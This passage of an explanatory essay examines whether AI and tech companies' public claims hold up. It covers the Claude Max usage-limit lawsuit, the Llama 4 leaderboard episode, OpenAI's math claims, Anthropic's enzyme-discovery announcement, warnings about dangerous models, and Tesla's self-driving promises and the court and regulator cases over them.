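Six Pro subscriptions would have cost $120. The other $80 of the Max 20x price mostly bought the ability to do more in a single session. But because the session limit was twenty times Pro's and the weekly limit only six times, a Max 20x subscriber who used every session fully would reach the weekly limit in 30 percent as many sessions as a Pro subscriber doing the same. Kahn says one full session could use 15 percent of his weekly allowance. At that rate, he would run out during the seventh of the 33 sessions that fit in a week.

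These figures are limited evidence because they are estimates for "most" users of one model, made almost a year before the lawsuit. For Opus 4, another Claude model, Anthropic told Max 5x subscribers to expect 15 to 35 hours a week and Max 20x subscribers 24 to 40, so doubling the price bought only 1.1 to 1.6 times as much. It gave Pro subscribers no figure for Opus 4, so Kahn's estimate that Max 20x provided six to eight times Pro's usage of that model assumes that Pro provided exactly a fifth of what Max 5x did.

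Kahn also quotes a subscriber who checked their own usage data after moving from Max 5x to Max 20x and calculated that their weekly allowance had grown by a factor of roughly 1.4 to 2.5. The plans' names implied a factor of 4, and the Sonnet figures imply about 1.7. One customer's measurements don't prove much, but they are consistent with the emails.

### Anthropic's defense

Anthropic says the multipliers referred to sessions. It argued in its first motion to dismiss that the plan terms made this clear and that any other reading required "impermissible leaps" (Mealey's, *Anthropic*, 2026). The plaintiffs filed an expanded complaint in September (Tate, *Anthropic users are taking the company to court over Max subscription terms*, 2026). Anthropic again asked the court to dismiss the case, calling it a "failed effort to accuse Anthropic of deception" (Law360, *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised'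 Fixed Claude Usage Rates*).

The argument in that headline is reasonable for hours, but the plaintiffs are complaining about a ratio. Anthropic could hardly guarantee a number of hours, because how long an allowance lasts depends on the model, the size of the software project and how many copies of Claude Code are running. It could still have set the weekly limit on Max 20x at twenty times Pro's.

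The argument about sessions is stronger. "20x more usage" does not specify a period, and the session multiplier was real. A programmer who uses Claude intensively one day a week might often reach Pro's session limit but never come near Max's weekly limit. Max may have given that customer everything the advertisement seemed to promise. But people who use Claude heavily every day have more reason to pay $200 a month, and they are the most likely to reach the weekly limit.

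Anthropic also told the court that confusion was unlikely to be widespread or reasonable because it had disclosed both kinds of limit on its website.

### Why the note did not settle the matter

In *ORDER on Motion to Dismiss*, Magistrate Judge Alex G. Tse (2026) began by noting that subscribers pay by the month, so they could plausibly take "20x more usage than Pro" to mean twenty times as much usage per month. He wrote that they don't get that much.

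On one of the main sales pages, an asterisk after "more usage" led to a qualifying note. Kahn quotes the notice at the bottom of the pricing page as "Usage limits apply", followed by sentences about tax and Anthropic's right to change its plans. *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Tse as observing that the explanation about sessions was "two hyperlinks away from the primary sales pages".

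By Kahn's account, a shopper who clicked on "usage limits" reached a page of advice on using Claude efficiently. That page linked to an article about the Max plan, which compared the plan with Pro and explained that weekly limits reset after seven days. He says the article did not define "session". Shoppers could subscribe without opening either page.

Even in large type beside the price, "Usage limits apply" would not have corrected the misunderstanding. Someone who expects twenty times Pro's monthly usage already expects a limit, but doesn't know that the weekly limit rises by a much smaller multiple than the session limit. A note can correct a misleading headline only if buyers are likely to see it before they pay and it states the fact that the headline led them to get wrong.

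Adding "per five-hour session" to the headline would have helped a great deal. Some buyers might still have assumed that the weekly limit rose by the same multiple, so advertising both multiples would have been safest.

### Which claims survived

The plaintiffs sued under three California consumer statutes and also claimed negligent misrepresentation, breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith implied in every contract.

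The first statute, the Consumers Legal Remedies Act, bans deceptive advertising of goods and services to consumers. Anthropic argued that a Claude subscription is neither a good nor a service. Tse rejected this argument. If it had succeeded, other sellers of AI subscriptions could have used it to avoid the statute.

Anthropic had more success arguing that the plaintiffs were not "consumers" under the act, which covers only purchases for personal, family or household purposes. Tse let Smith's claim under the act proceed but dismissed Kahn's, because Kahn had not given enough detail to show that he used Claude Max for himself rather than for business.

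The distinction could matter a good deal later, since many people who pay $200 a month for a coding tool presumably use it for work. The FTC Act has no such restriction. Kahn and other Max subscribers who cannot show personal use may have to rely on two other claims that Constantin lists as surviving, breach of contract and negligent misrepresentation, which means making a false statement without reasonable grounds for believing it.

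Tse dismissed the claims under the other two statutes, California's Unfair Competition Law and False Advertising Law. He had already found the advertising plausibly misleading, so he presumably saw some other defect in how the plaintiffs had presented these claims. He also rejected the argument that Anthropic had acted unfairly by tightening usage limits in the middle of a billing period. He allowed the plaintiffs to revise all the claims he dismissed.

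### What the ruling leaves undecided

When a defendant asks a court to dismiss a case at this stage, the judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether the law would then give them a remedy. Judges rarely dismiss deception claims this early. To do so, Tse would have had to conclude that the advertisement itself made it impossible for the plaintiffs to prove that a reasonable consumer was likely to be deceived. Anthropic's failure to get the claim dismissed is therefore weak evidence that it will lose the case.

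Tse has not found that Anthropic broke the law. To win on the surviving statutory claim, Smith will have to prove that the advertising could mislead a significant portion of reasonable consumers. A survey of shoppers could help either side, depending on how many take "20x more usage" to mean usage over a month. Anthropic could also produce records of how often Max subscribers reached the weekly limit. If few did, most customers lost little in practice, although some may still have paid for capacity they wrongly believed they had in reserve.

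The plaintiffs also want to represent other subscribers. In the original complaint, Kahn proposed a class of everyone in the United States who had bought a Max plan on Anthropic's website or desktop application since April 9, 2025. He estimated that the class had thousands of members. Some of them bought their plans before Anthropic announced the weekly limits, so the advertisement may have been accurate when they first paid. The court would have to consider whether they belong in the same lawsuit as people who bought plans after the announcement.

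It may also have to establish what the weekly limits were in 2026, because the July 2025 figures may no longer have applied when Kahn upgraded. Anthropic published newer figures when it renamed the plans on October 30, a week before the ruling. Max 5x became Max and Max 20x became Ultra, at the same prices, and Anthropic removed the five-hour limit for verified Ultra accounts. According to a Taiwanese news report, *Claude更名Ultra，已驗證帳號取消五小時額度限制* (林, 2026), Anthropic's help pages now describe Max as offering five times Pro's usage both per session and per week, and Ultra as offering ten times Pro's usage per week. The weekly limits reportedly did not change with the names.

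On these figures, the $100 plan now provides its advertised multiple over the week as well as in each session. The $200 plan provided half its advertised multiple over the week just before Anthropic dropped "20x" from the name. A unit of weekly usage now costs $20 on Pro, Max and Ultra, so the most expensive plan still gives no bulk discount on weekly usage. The complaint's figure of 6 may differ from the help page's 10 because Anthropic raised the limits after July 2025, or because the two numbers measure different things.

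The new description includes the weekly comparison that the old headline left out, but the lawsuit concerns what Anthropic told people before the change. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic faces lawsuit over Claude Max 20x advertising*, the plaintiffs had until December 2 to revise their complaint. If they did not, Anthropic must answer the existing one by December 16.

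## Benchmark scores, scientific discoveries and models called too dangerous to release

AI companies also describe what their systems can do outside sales material, such as in public rankings, research papers and staff members' social media posts. Other researchers do most of the work of checking these claims, usually without pay and often within days.

### A special version of Llama 4

In April 2025 the ranking site LMArena publicly rebuked Meta over its new family of models, Llama 4. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) copied the statement to his blog. Visitors to LMArena type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings, in which a model with a 20-point lead over another wins about 53 percent of the time.

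Meta lets anyone download Llama 4. In its launch message, which Willison also kept, Meta said that the model called Maverick had a "best-in-class performance to cost ratio", and in the same sentence gave an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". People could download Maverick, but not the version that got that score.

LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized this version to appeal to human voters, and it tightened its policies. It also published more than 2,000 of the contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted answers, with frequent emoticons. The public version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when LMArena tested it.

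Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimized for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges that LMArena had no specific rule against customized models and that Meta had labeled its entry "Experimental". But Meta had not said that the score belonged to a different version from the one it was giving away.

The score was real and based on many votes, and Meta had no reason to doubt it. But it was likely to mislead readers, most of whom would assume that a score in a product announcement described the product, just as car buyers assume that the advertised mileage is for the car on sale. Like "Usage limits apply" on Anthropic's pricing page, the word "experimental" suggested a difference but left out the one that mattered.

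A company can also get a flattering score by entering many versions and publishing only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified private entries on LMArena partly by asking the models who had made them, and traced 27 to Meta in the period before Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and luck typically moved each score by 10 points up or down, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Readers can allow for this only if the company tells them how many versions it tried.

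### Ten Erdős problems that others had already solved

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, and fellow mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public list of them online. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Bloom had to work out what some of the vaguer problems meant, and he hoped that modern methods would resolve the more obscure ones.

In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, had identified ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", as quoted in eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*.

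Bloom replied almost at once that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025)). On his site, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom had missed. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of the posts after Demis Hassabis, who runs the rival Google DeepMind, had called the episode "embarrassing".

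Sellke's wording was accurate and Weil's was false, though they differed by only a few words. Weil probably believed what he wrote, but he relied on a label on a website, and anyone who opened the papers GPT-5 had found would have seen that he was wrong. Readers had good reason to take the post as fact, since it came from the executive in charge of the company's scientific work and gave an exact number. If a court treated a post like this as promotion for GPT-5, his sincerity would not have helped him under the consumer-law test.

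GPT-5 had still done something useful, since finding an old proof under a different name in a forgotten journal can save a mathematician months. Weil's claim was false when he made it, although AI systems later solved open problems themselves. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reports that by September 2026 the company had a model that had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and more than 100 other long-standing problems.

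### 722 manuscripts and one wrong sign

As OpenAI's results became more important, mathematicians demanded higher standards in how it presented them. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (August 2026), some accused the company of research misconduct. One of them, Francesco Fournier-Facio, said that "OpenAI is now fully participating in high-level research" and wanted it held to the same academic standards as everyone else. OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the results and already met the standards expected of human mathematicians.

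OpenAI then began consulting an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. On October 6 the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company drew on the group's advice. The company also supplied rules for revising the papers and many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step.

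OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. One contained a sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse), which invalidated its argument and a construction that two other papers used. OpenAI announced the withdrawal in the collection's public revision history, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

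Three of the 722 papers have been withdrawn, or about 0.4 percent. More errors may turn up among the papers without a Lean proof, but OpenAI warned that these might contain mistakes (Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). The warning was in the introduction to the collection, where mathematicians using the papers would find it. The mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (quoted in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI maths release*).

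OpenAI also disclosed the total number tried, which the Llama 4 announcement had left out. OpenAI said it had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model made headway on roughly 9 percent. Without that total, readers could easily have assumed that the model solves most problems it is given.

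So the three withdrawn papers made false claims, but OpenAI seems to have believed them, gave its grounds and told readers how far to trust them. Few people ask more than that of human mathematicians. The researchers who object to the closed model still have a fair point. Mathematicians can judge a proof from the text alone, but nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the attempts to check its claim that an average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI published ten summaries of the model's reasoning, which help a little.

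### Who discovered the enzyme system?

Anthropic's announcement of September 23, 2026, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, relied much more heavily on a claim about how the work was done. It said that Claude had "autonomously discovered" the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". It also introduced the company's new biology group and laboratory.

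The search began with a prompt to look for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that write DNA from an RNA template. About 950 copies of Claude worked for 21 hours and narrowed some 200,000 of these enzymes to 3,500 candidates, then to 20. One copy, reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme, found a row of evenly spaced repeats. It compared the enzyme with known families, counted the repeats, searched the literature and passed the case to human reviewers (张 (2026), in *总编辑圈点丨人类仅给出高层检索方向，AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统*).

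The repeats resemble part of CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's scientists found that during infection by one virus, the repeats were copied into distinct short RNA molecules, so they probably have a function. Nobody yet knows what it is, and nobody has shown that the system edits genes. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) quotes outside scientists. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called the work "genuinely intriguing". Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas said AI systems like Claude are good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts", and pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

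Within four days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected in the *New York Times*. He said his team had been studying these enzymes for four years and had used Claude heavily (Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog*). Drafts of his dissertation were in his private Claude account. He later told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding". Mestre does not allege that the company deliberately took his work, and says he could not prove it. He thinks it more likely that the search involved more human guidance than "autonomous" suggests.

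Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not see them, according to the *Times* story, which The Irish Times also ran as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If that is right, Mestre's drafts could not have reached the search. But Anthropic's reply does not address his other suspicion, about human guidance.

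The announcement contained at least three claims, and the evidence for some is much stronger than for others. The repeats exist, and other biologists can look for them in the same DNA. It is uncertain whether Claude was the first to notice them. Anthropic said only that it appeared to be, which was reasonable when nothing in print contradicted it. Weil had the earlier papers in front of him, but Mestre's work was unpublished. Mestre's account could still be right, and dated drafts would strongly support it.

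The claim of autonomy is the hardest to assess, partly because the word is vague. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, a preprint by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, says that the session transcripts show Claude identifying the family by reading its DNA directly. It also says that the researchers chose reverse transcriptases as the test case, and they built the system in which the agents ran. A biologist might call that high-level direction or the hard part. Many readers of the headline would probably picture less human involvement than there was. Anthropic has stood by the claim, and outsiders have had nothing with which to confirm or refute it. Publishing the full prompt and the complete transcripts would let other scientists judge it.

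This is the main limit on correction by other researchers. Bloom could refute Weil in a few minutes because he knew what his list meant, and LMArena held the records of Meta's votes. Correction also depends on experts giving up their time, and checking 722 manuscripts would take a great many of them. Like the NAD's reviews, it doesn't help people who have already bought the product. Academic norms are less strict than the duty of substantiation, since they let researchers publish work that turns out to be wrong, provided they show how they did it, credit their predecessors and correct mistakes. These norms work less well when the company withholds part of its work.

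### Warnings as advertisements

Critics also accuse AI companies of exaggerating how dangerous their models are. They argue that these warnings amount to boasting, because a model that could bring down a bank must be very capable.

The standard example is GPT-2, a program that continued whatever text a person gave it. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but withheld the full version, saying people might use it to produce fake news, spam or impersonations. The company called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure" and released larger versions in stages. Some researchers complained that OpenAI was attracting headlines while preventing others from checking its work. In August two computer scientists from Brown University built and released their own copy. OpenAI published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

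GPT-2 was weak by later standards. OpenAI's partners at Cornell University found that people rated its text as only slightly more credible than text from the next-largest version, which was already public. Withholding it looks overcautious in hindsight, but being overcautious is not the same as being dishonest. OpenAI had said that misuse was possible and that it was unsure, so its warning was closer to a sincere forecast than to a claim of fact. The phrase "too dangerous to release", which many people remember, came mostly from the press.

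In April 2026, Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. One example it gave was a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic said it would not offer the model to the general public. Instead, it gave access to a group of technology companies and other organizations so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

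Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "fear-based marketing", though he runs a competitor and OpenAI had itself withheld GPT-2. The security firm AISLE made a better-supported objection. It gave small, freely available models the relevant pieces of code and found that they could spot some of the same flaws, so perhaps Mythos was less special than Anthropic had suggested. But searching a few lines that somebody else has picked out is much easier than searching an entire operating system, and building a working attack is harder still.

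Outside evidence has mostly supported Anthropic on this point. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. The simulated network had no defenders watching it, so the test does not show that the model could break into a well-protected company. Whatever Anthropic's motives, the model also found real flaws in software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported fixing 271 vulnerabilities that the model had found.

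The sceptics have a stronger case in biology. Cremieux, in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, argues that the company makes "strong public claims about biological risk" with little public evidence that its models are competent at biology. Cremieux worries more that frightened governments will respond with rules that hold back new medicines. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) had argued that the abilities that make AI useful to scientists could also help people who want to do harm, so a developer should measure and reduce that risk.

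There is now more evidence of competence than the essay acknowledges. The preprint on the enzyme system credits Mythos 5, a later model in the same series, with noticing the repeats. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* also describes tests of Claude's ability to design small proteins that latch onto a chosen target, as many medicines do. But skill in biology is only part of the warning's claim. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would also need materials, equipment and practical skill, and a model that helps an expert find an enzyme may be much less help to a novice with bad intentions.

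Anthropic has lost some goodwill over the restrictions. Its public model, Claude Fable 5, passes certain requests to an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, and pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* quotes a complaint that this made it "a bit dumb" for work on Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic said that Fable 5 handled 95 percent of cases itself and that the company was trying to reduce false alarms, but the share of requests passed to Opus 4.8 could be much higher among biologists. A company that cared only about publicity could have issued the warning without the safeguards, so the safeguards are some evidence that Anthropic believes what it says. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because scarcity can also make a product more desirable, and the selected organizations included some of the largest potential customers in the world.

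### What would substantiate a claim of danger

A warning on most products, such as a drowsiness label on a medicine, doesn't suggest that the product works better. But an AI model's dangerous abilities are often the same as its useful ones. The skill that lets a model break into a network also lets it find the network's weaknesses before a criminal does, and a security company would pay for that. So anyone who calls a model too dangerous to release is also implying a checkable claim about its performance, even if they mention only the risk.

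The ordinary test for deception can apply to a claim that promotes a sale. An exaggerated warning could mislead customers about how capable the product is, just as an exaggerated benchmark score could. Silence isn't necessarily safe either, because a company that plays down a real danger could mislead the same customers about something more important. Whether it warns of a danger or plays one down, the company needs evidence for what it says.

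The most direct way to test whether a model helps amateurs do something dangerous is a controlled comparison. Researchers give two groups of similar people a harmless task that requires skills like those the dangerous one would. One group can use the model, while the other has only the internet and existing AI tools. The difference between their results measures what the model adds. A high score on a biology exam can't show this, because the same information may be easy to find online. The task must also test the hard part of the dangerous activity. If that part is laboratory work, a written plan is weak evidence that the model helps.

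For software flaws, the evidence can be more concrete. A company can report how many programs the model examined, how many flaws it flagged, how many of those were real and how many led to a working attack. It can also run older models on the same programs with the same instructions, which would answer most of AISLE's objection. Ideally, an outside group would choose the programs and run the test.

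Publishing the best evidence may help attackers. Anthropic used a partial solution for some of the software flaws that Mythos Preview found. It computed a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, from each unpublished report and released only the hash. Nobody can reconstruct the report from its hash, but changing even one letter of the report would produce a different hash. Once the software's makers have fixed the flaw, Anthropic can publish the report, and anyone can confirm that it matches the hash released months earlier. Biology has no equivalent, because weaknesses in the human body can't be fixed that quickly. Outside experts would have to examine biological evidence in confidence and publish their conclusions.

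## Predictions by AI executives and Tesla's promise of self-driving cars

Outside experts could test Mythos Preview soon after Anthropic announced it, but nobody can test a model that a company expects to build next year. AI executives often predict what their systems will do in one, two or five years, and people choose careers, investments and cars partly because of these predictions.

### When an opinion can mislead

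The leading U.S. decision on statements of opinion is the Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, a pharmacy company, told investors before a share offering that it believed its contracts with drug makers were legal. The federal government later accused the company of taking kickbacks, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued.

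Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a sincere opinion does not become a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. In her example, a chief executive says that her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market. If a rival brought out a sharper one last month, her statement is false, even if she didn't know. If she says "I believe" they have the highest resolution, the statement is true as long as she believes it.

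The words "I think" don't protect everything that follows them. Suppose a robot maker's chief executive says, "I think our robot will fold laundry by Christmas, because it already folds towels." She has said something false if she privately expects the work to take three more years, or if the robot can't fold towels. She may also have misled people if nobody at the company has estimated a date, or if her engineers have told her that Christmas is impossible. Kagan reasoned that an opinion can imply that the speaker has made some inquiry and that the opinion fairly matches what the speaker knows. But a speaker need not mention every fact that points the other way, so leaving out the doubts of one engineer among twenty would probably not make the forecast misleading.

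A promise also tells people what the speaker intends to do. California's Civil Code treats a promise made with no intention of keeping it as a form of fraud. An English judge gave the classic reason in 1885, when he called the state of a man's mind "as much a fact as the state of his digestion". Breaking a promise doesn't prove this kind of fraud, because people often fail to do what they meant to do. Better evidence would be that the company had already cancelled the project when it made the promise.

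### The special protection for forecasts to investors

In 1995 Congress gave listed companies extra protection when investors sue them over forecasts. Under the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, a company can qualify in either of two main ways. It can label the statement as a forecast and add "meaningful" warnings about important factors that could make it wrong. Even without such warnings, the company is protected if the investors fail to prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false.

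A warning that "results may differ" is too general to count as meaningful. The law firm Pillsbury explains that a company also can't warn that a problem might occur when it is already happening. For example, a company whose chip supplier has cancelled its order can't protect its sales forecast by warning that chips might arrive late.

Because either route is enough, a company might be able to protect a forecast it knows to be false by adding good warnings. In its report on the law, Congress told courts not to examine the speaker's state of mind when they assess the warnings, according to Paul Weiss, another law firm. Horwich, in *Cleaning the Murky Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements*, argues that adequate warnings are a complete defense even if there is proof that the speaker knew the forecast was false. But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has urged courts to consider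 what the company knew about past events. The two positions may be closer in practice, because a company that knows its forecast is hopeless usually knows why, and a warning that hides the reason is hardly meaningful.

The safe harbor has large gaps. A parallel section of the U.S. Code excludes forecasts made in connection with a company's initial public offering, when investors have the least experience of its promises. It also excludes statements in formal financial accounts and takeover offers. Companies that don't yet file public reports can't use the safe harbor, so it wouldn't cover a private AI startup raising money. Such companies can rely on an older, judge-made doctrine called "bespeaks caution". That doctrine also requires adequate warnings and, according to Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), no intent to deceive.

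The 1995 law limits only private suits under the securities statutes. It gives a company no defense against the FTC or against customers who sue under state consumer-protection law. A forecast that the law protects from investors' suits could therefore still expose the company to legal action if it was also made to car buyers.

### A decade of dates for self-driving Teslas

Courts and regulators have tested these rules the longest on Tesla, the electric car maker run by Elon Musk. Since 2016 Tesla has sold an optional package called Full Self-Driving. It can steer, brake and follow traffic signals, but in customers' cars a person must still supervise it. Musk has repeatedly given dates by which it would do more.

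| Date of prediction | What Musk or Tesla predicted | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | An owner in Los Angeles could summon a car from New York | About two years |
| October 2016 | A Tesla would drive from Los Angeles to New York without "a single touch" | End of 2017 |
| May 2017 | The drive was still on schedule, with only software left to finish | End of 2017 |
| May 2019 | The drive would happen, and every owner with the package could repeat it | End of 2019 |
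| 2025 | Customers' cars would drive without supervision | End of 2025 |
| October 2026 | Customers' cars would do so inside Tesla's robotaxi zones | Second quarter of 2027 |
| December 2026 | Unsupervised driving would work everywhere on Earth | 2027 |

In August 2025 Tesla did not dispute that it had yet to deliver the cross-country capability. Amoussou (2026) reported in *Tesla : promise pour fin 2025, la conduite autonome d'Elon Musk attendra 2027* that Tesla also missed the 2025 deadline. The target it set on October 21 was narrower than the old one. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that Tesla planned to add owners' cars to its small fleet of driverless taxis, which operates only in limited areas.

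Musk then said he was "99% confident" that unsupervised driving would work worldwide in 2027. He was more cautious minutes later, when a shareholder asked about owning a Cybercab, which Tesla designed to operate without a driver (Ehsan (2026), in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*).

### Why the shareholders lost

Two benefit funds for employees of Oakland County, Michigan, led a suit accusing Tesla and Musk of misleading investors between 2019 and 2023 about the safety, abilities and timetable of Tesla's self-driving technology. A federal judge dismissed the case in September 2024. She found that most of the statements fell under the safe harbor, were too general or were not false when Musk made them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024). Tesla's lawyers had argued that several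 statements about safety and timing were puffery, and the electric-car news site Electrek reported that the judge agreed.

In *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal of the investors' suit. The court applied *Omnicare* to the timetable and found that at least four of the eight disputed statements were clearly opinions, and that the investors had not alleged facts showing that Musk did not believe them.

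The investors' most promising evidence was what Tesla had told California regulators in late 2020 and March 2021. But these letters could not show that Musk's earlier statements were false when he made them. Tesla had told the regulators that he was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement", not that his timetable was impossible. Extrapolation is a basis for a forecast, though not necessarily a good one.

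Investors suing for this kind of fraud must also show intent or extreme recklessness. Tesla's repeated warnings that the technology might take longer than planned counted against both. Musk had sold many of his shares, but after the corrective news had come out, and he needed cash to buy Twitter. The court declined to reconsider the decision in January 2026 (Mealey's, *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology*, 2026). The ruling does not bind other courts as precedent.

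The judges found that the investors had described too little evidence of fraud to continue, but did not find that Musk's dates were reasonable. Enough evidence is hard to provide at such an early stage, because the best evidence of what an executive believed is often in the company's internal documents. The 1995 law generally stops investors from demanding those documents until their complaint has survived a motion to dismiss.

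Tesla's long run of missed dates is better evidence of a bad forecasting method than of lying, because one mistaken assumption about the pace of progress could have caused Tesla to miss all of them. If the deadlines had been independent, an honest forecaster who gave each of five a 70 percent chance would have had only about a 0.24 percent chance (0.3 to the fifth power) of missing all five. After enough misses, a speaker who keeps using the same method has a weaker basis for predictions than their confident wording implies. But investors can look up the record, which makes it harder for them to say that the latest date misled them.

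### What the customers bought

Thomas LoSavio paid Tesla $8,000 in early 2017 for Full Self-Driving and a more basic driving package. He later sued on behalf of other California customers. His evidence included Musk's prediction about the drive to New York and a statement on Tesla's website that every car it made had "the hardware needed for full self-driving capability". Musk had said the hardware was good enough for Level 5, the highest level on the industry's scale, at which a car can drive anywhere without a human driver.

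Tesla's statement about hardware was in the present tense but depended on a forecast. Nobody had built a car that could drive itself everywhere, so nobody knew what cameras and computing power one would need. A buyer would reasonably have assumed that Tesla knew. Musk later said that Tesla would have to replace the Hardware 3 computers in the cars of people who had bought the package, and that this would be "painful and difficult". In *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, Lambert (2026) reports that shareholders voted a question about those upgrades into their top five for the October 2026 earnings call, but Tesla skipped it.

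Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed some customers to sue as a group in *In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation* (2025), but only over the statement about hardware. The prediction about the drive to New York had appeared at a news conference and in a few tweets, one of which drew only about 300 reactions, so she couldn't assume that most buyers had seen it.

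The hardware statement was on Tesla's Autopilot web page from October 2016 to August 2024. Tesla pointed out that in December 2019 only about 14,000 of its site's 11 million visitors opened that page. Lin replied that most visitors weren't buying Full Self-Driving, and that people about to spend thousands of dollars on it would probably read the page describing it. Buyers had few other places to look, since Tesla doesn't pay for traditional advertising, a fact Tushnet (2025) also noted in *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*.

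Tesla also relied on a notice that self-driving features depended on software validation and regulatory approval. Lin did not think this contradicted the hardware statement, because a buyer could believe that the car had the right equipment and needed only permission. The notice may even have misled buyers further. LoSavio produced evidence that Tesla had not applied for the approval it would need in California, so buyers who blamed regulators for the delay would have been wrong.

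The Ninth Circuit threw out Lin's order on October 16, 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supported Tesla in the appeal, says the court did so because the drivers had not shown that the whole class saw the statement. *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the ruling did not decide whether Tesla's advertising was false and that the case is still pending. Tesla denies the claims. The drivers have asked the full court to review the decision (*Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*, Law360). If they fail, many customers may get nothing even if the statement was false, because few people would pay for years of litigation to recover $8,000.

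### The regulator's case about two names

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had an easier task because it did not have to show what each buyer had read, and it challenged Tesla's descriptions of cars already on sale. In November 2023 it accused Tesla of misleading people with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It also objected to a claim that the system was designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

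Tesla replied that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had implicitly approved them. It also said the case violated its right to free speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023).

An administrative judge heard the case in July 2025 and sided with the DMV. In a passage quoted by the Daily Dot, the judge wrote that a reasonable consumer would probably expect a car with "Full Self-Driving Capability" to travel safely without a person's constant attention. According to Electrek (2026), the judge also said the name "Autopilot" followed a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". The word "Capability" is similarly ambiguous, since it could describe what a car does now or what it might do after a future update.

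The California DMV adopted the findings that December but softened the penalty (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before suspending its sales license. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and avoided the suspension (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

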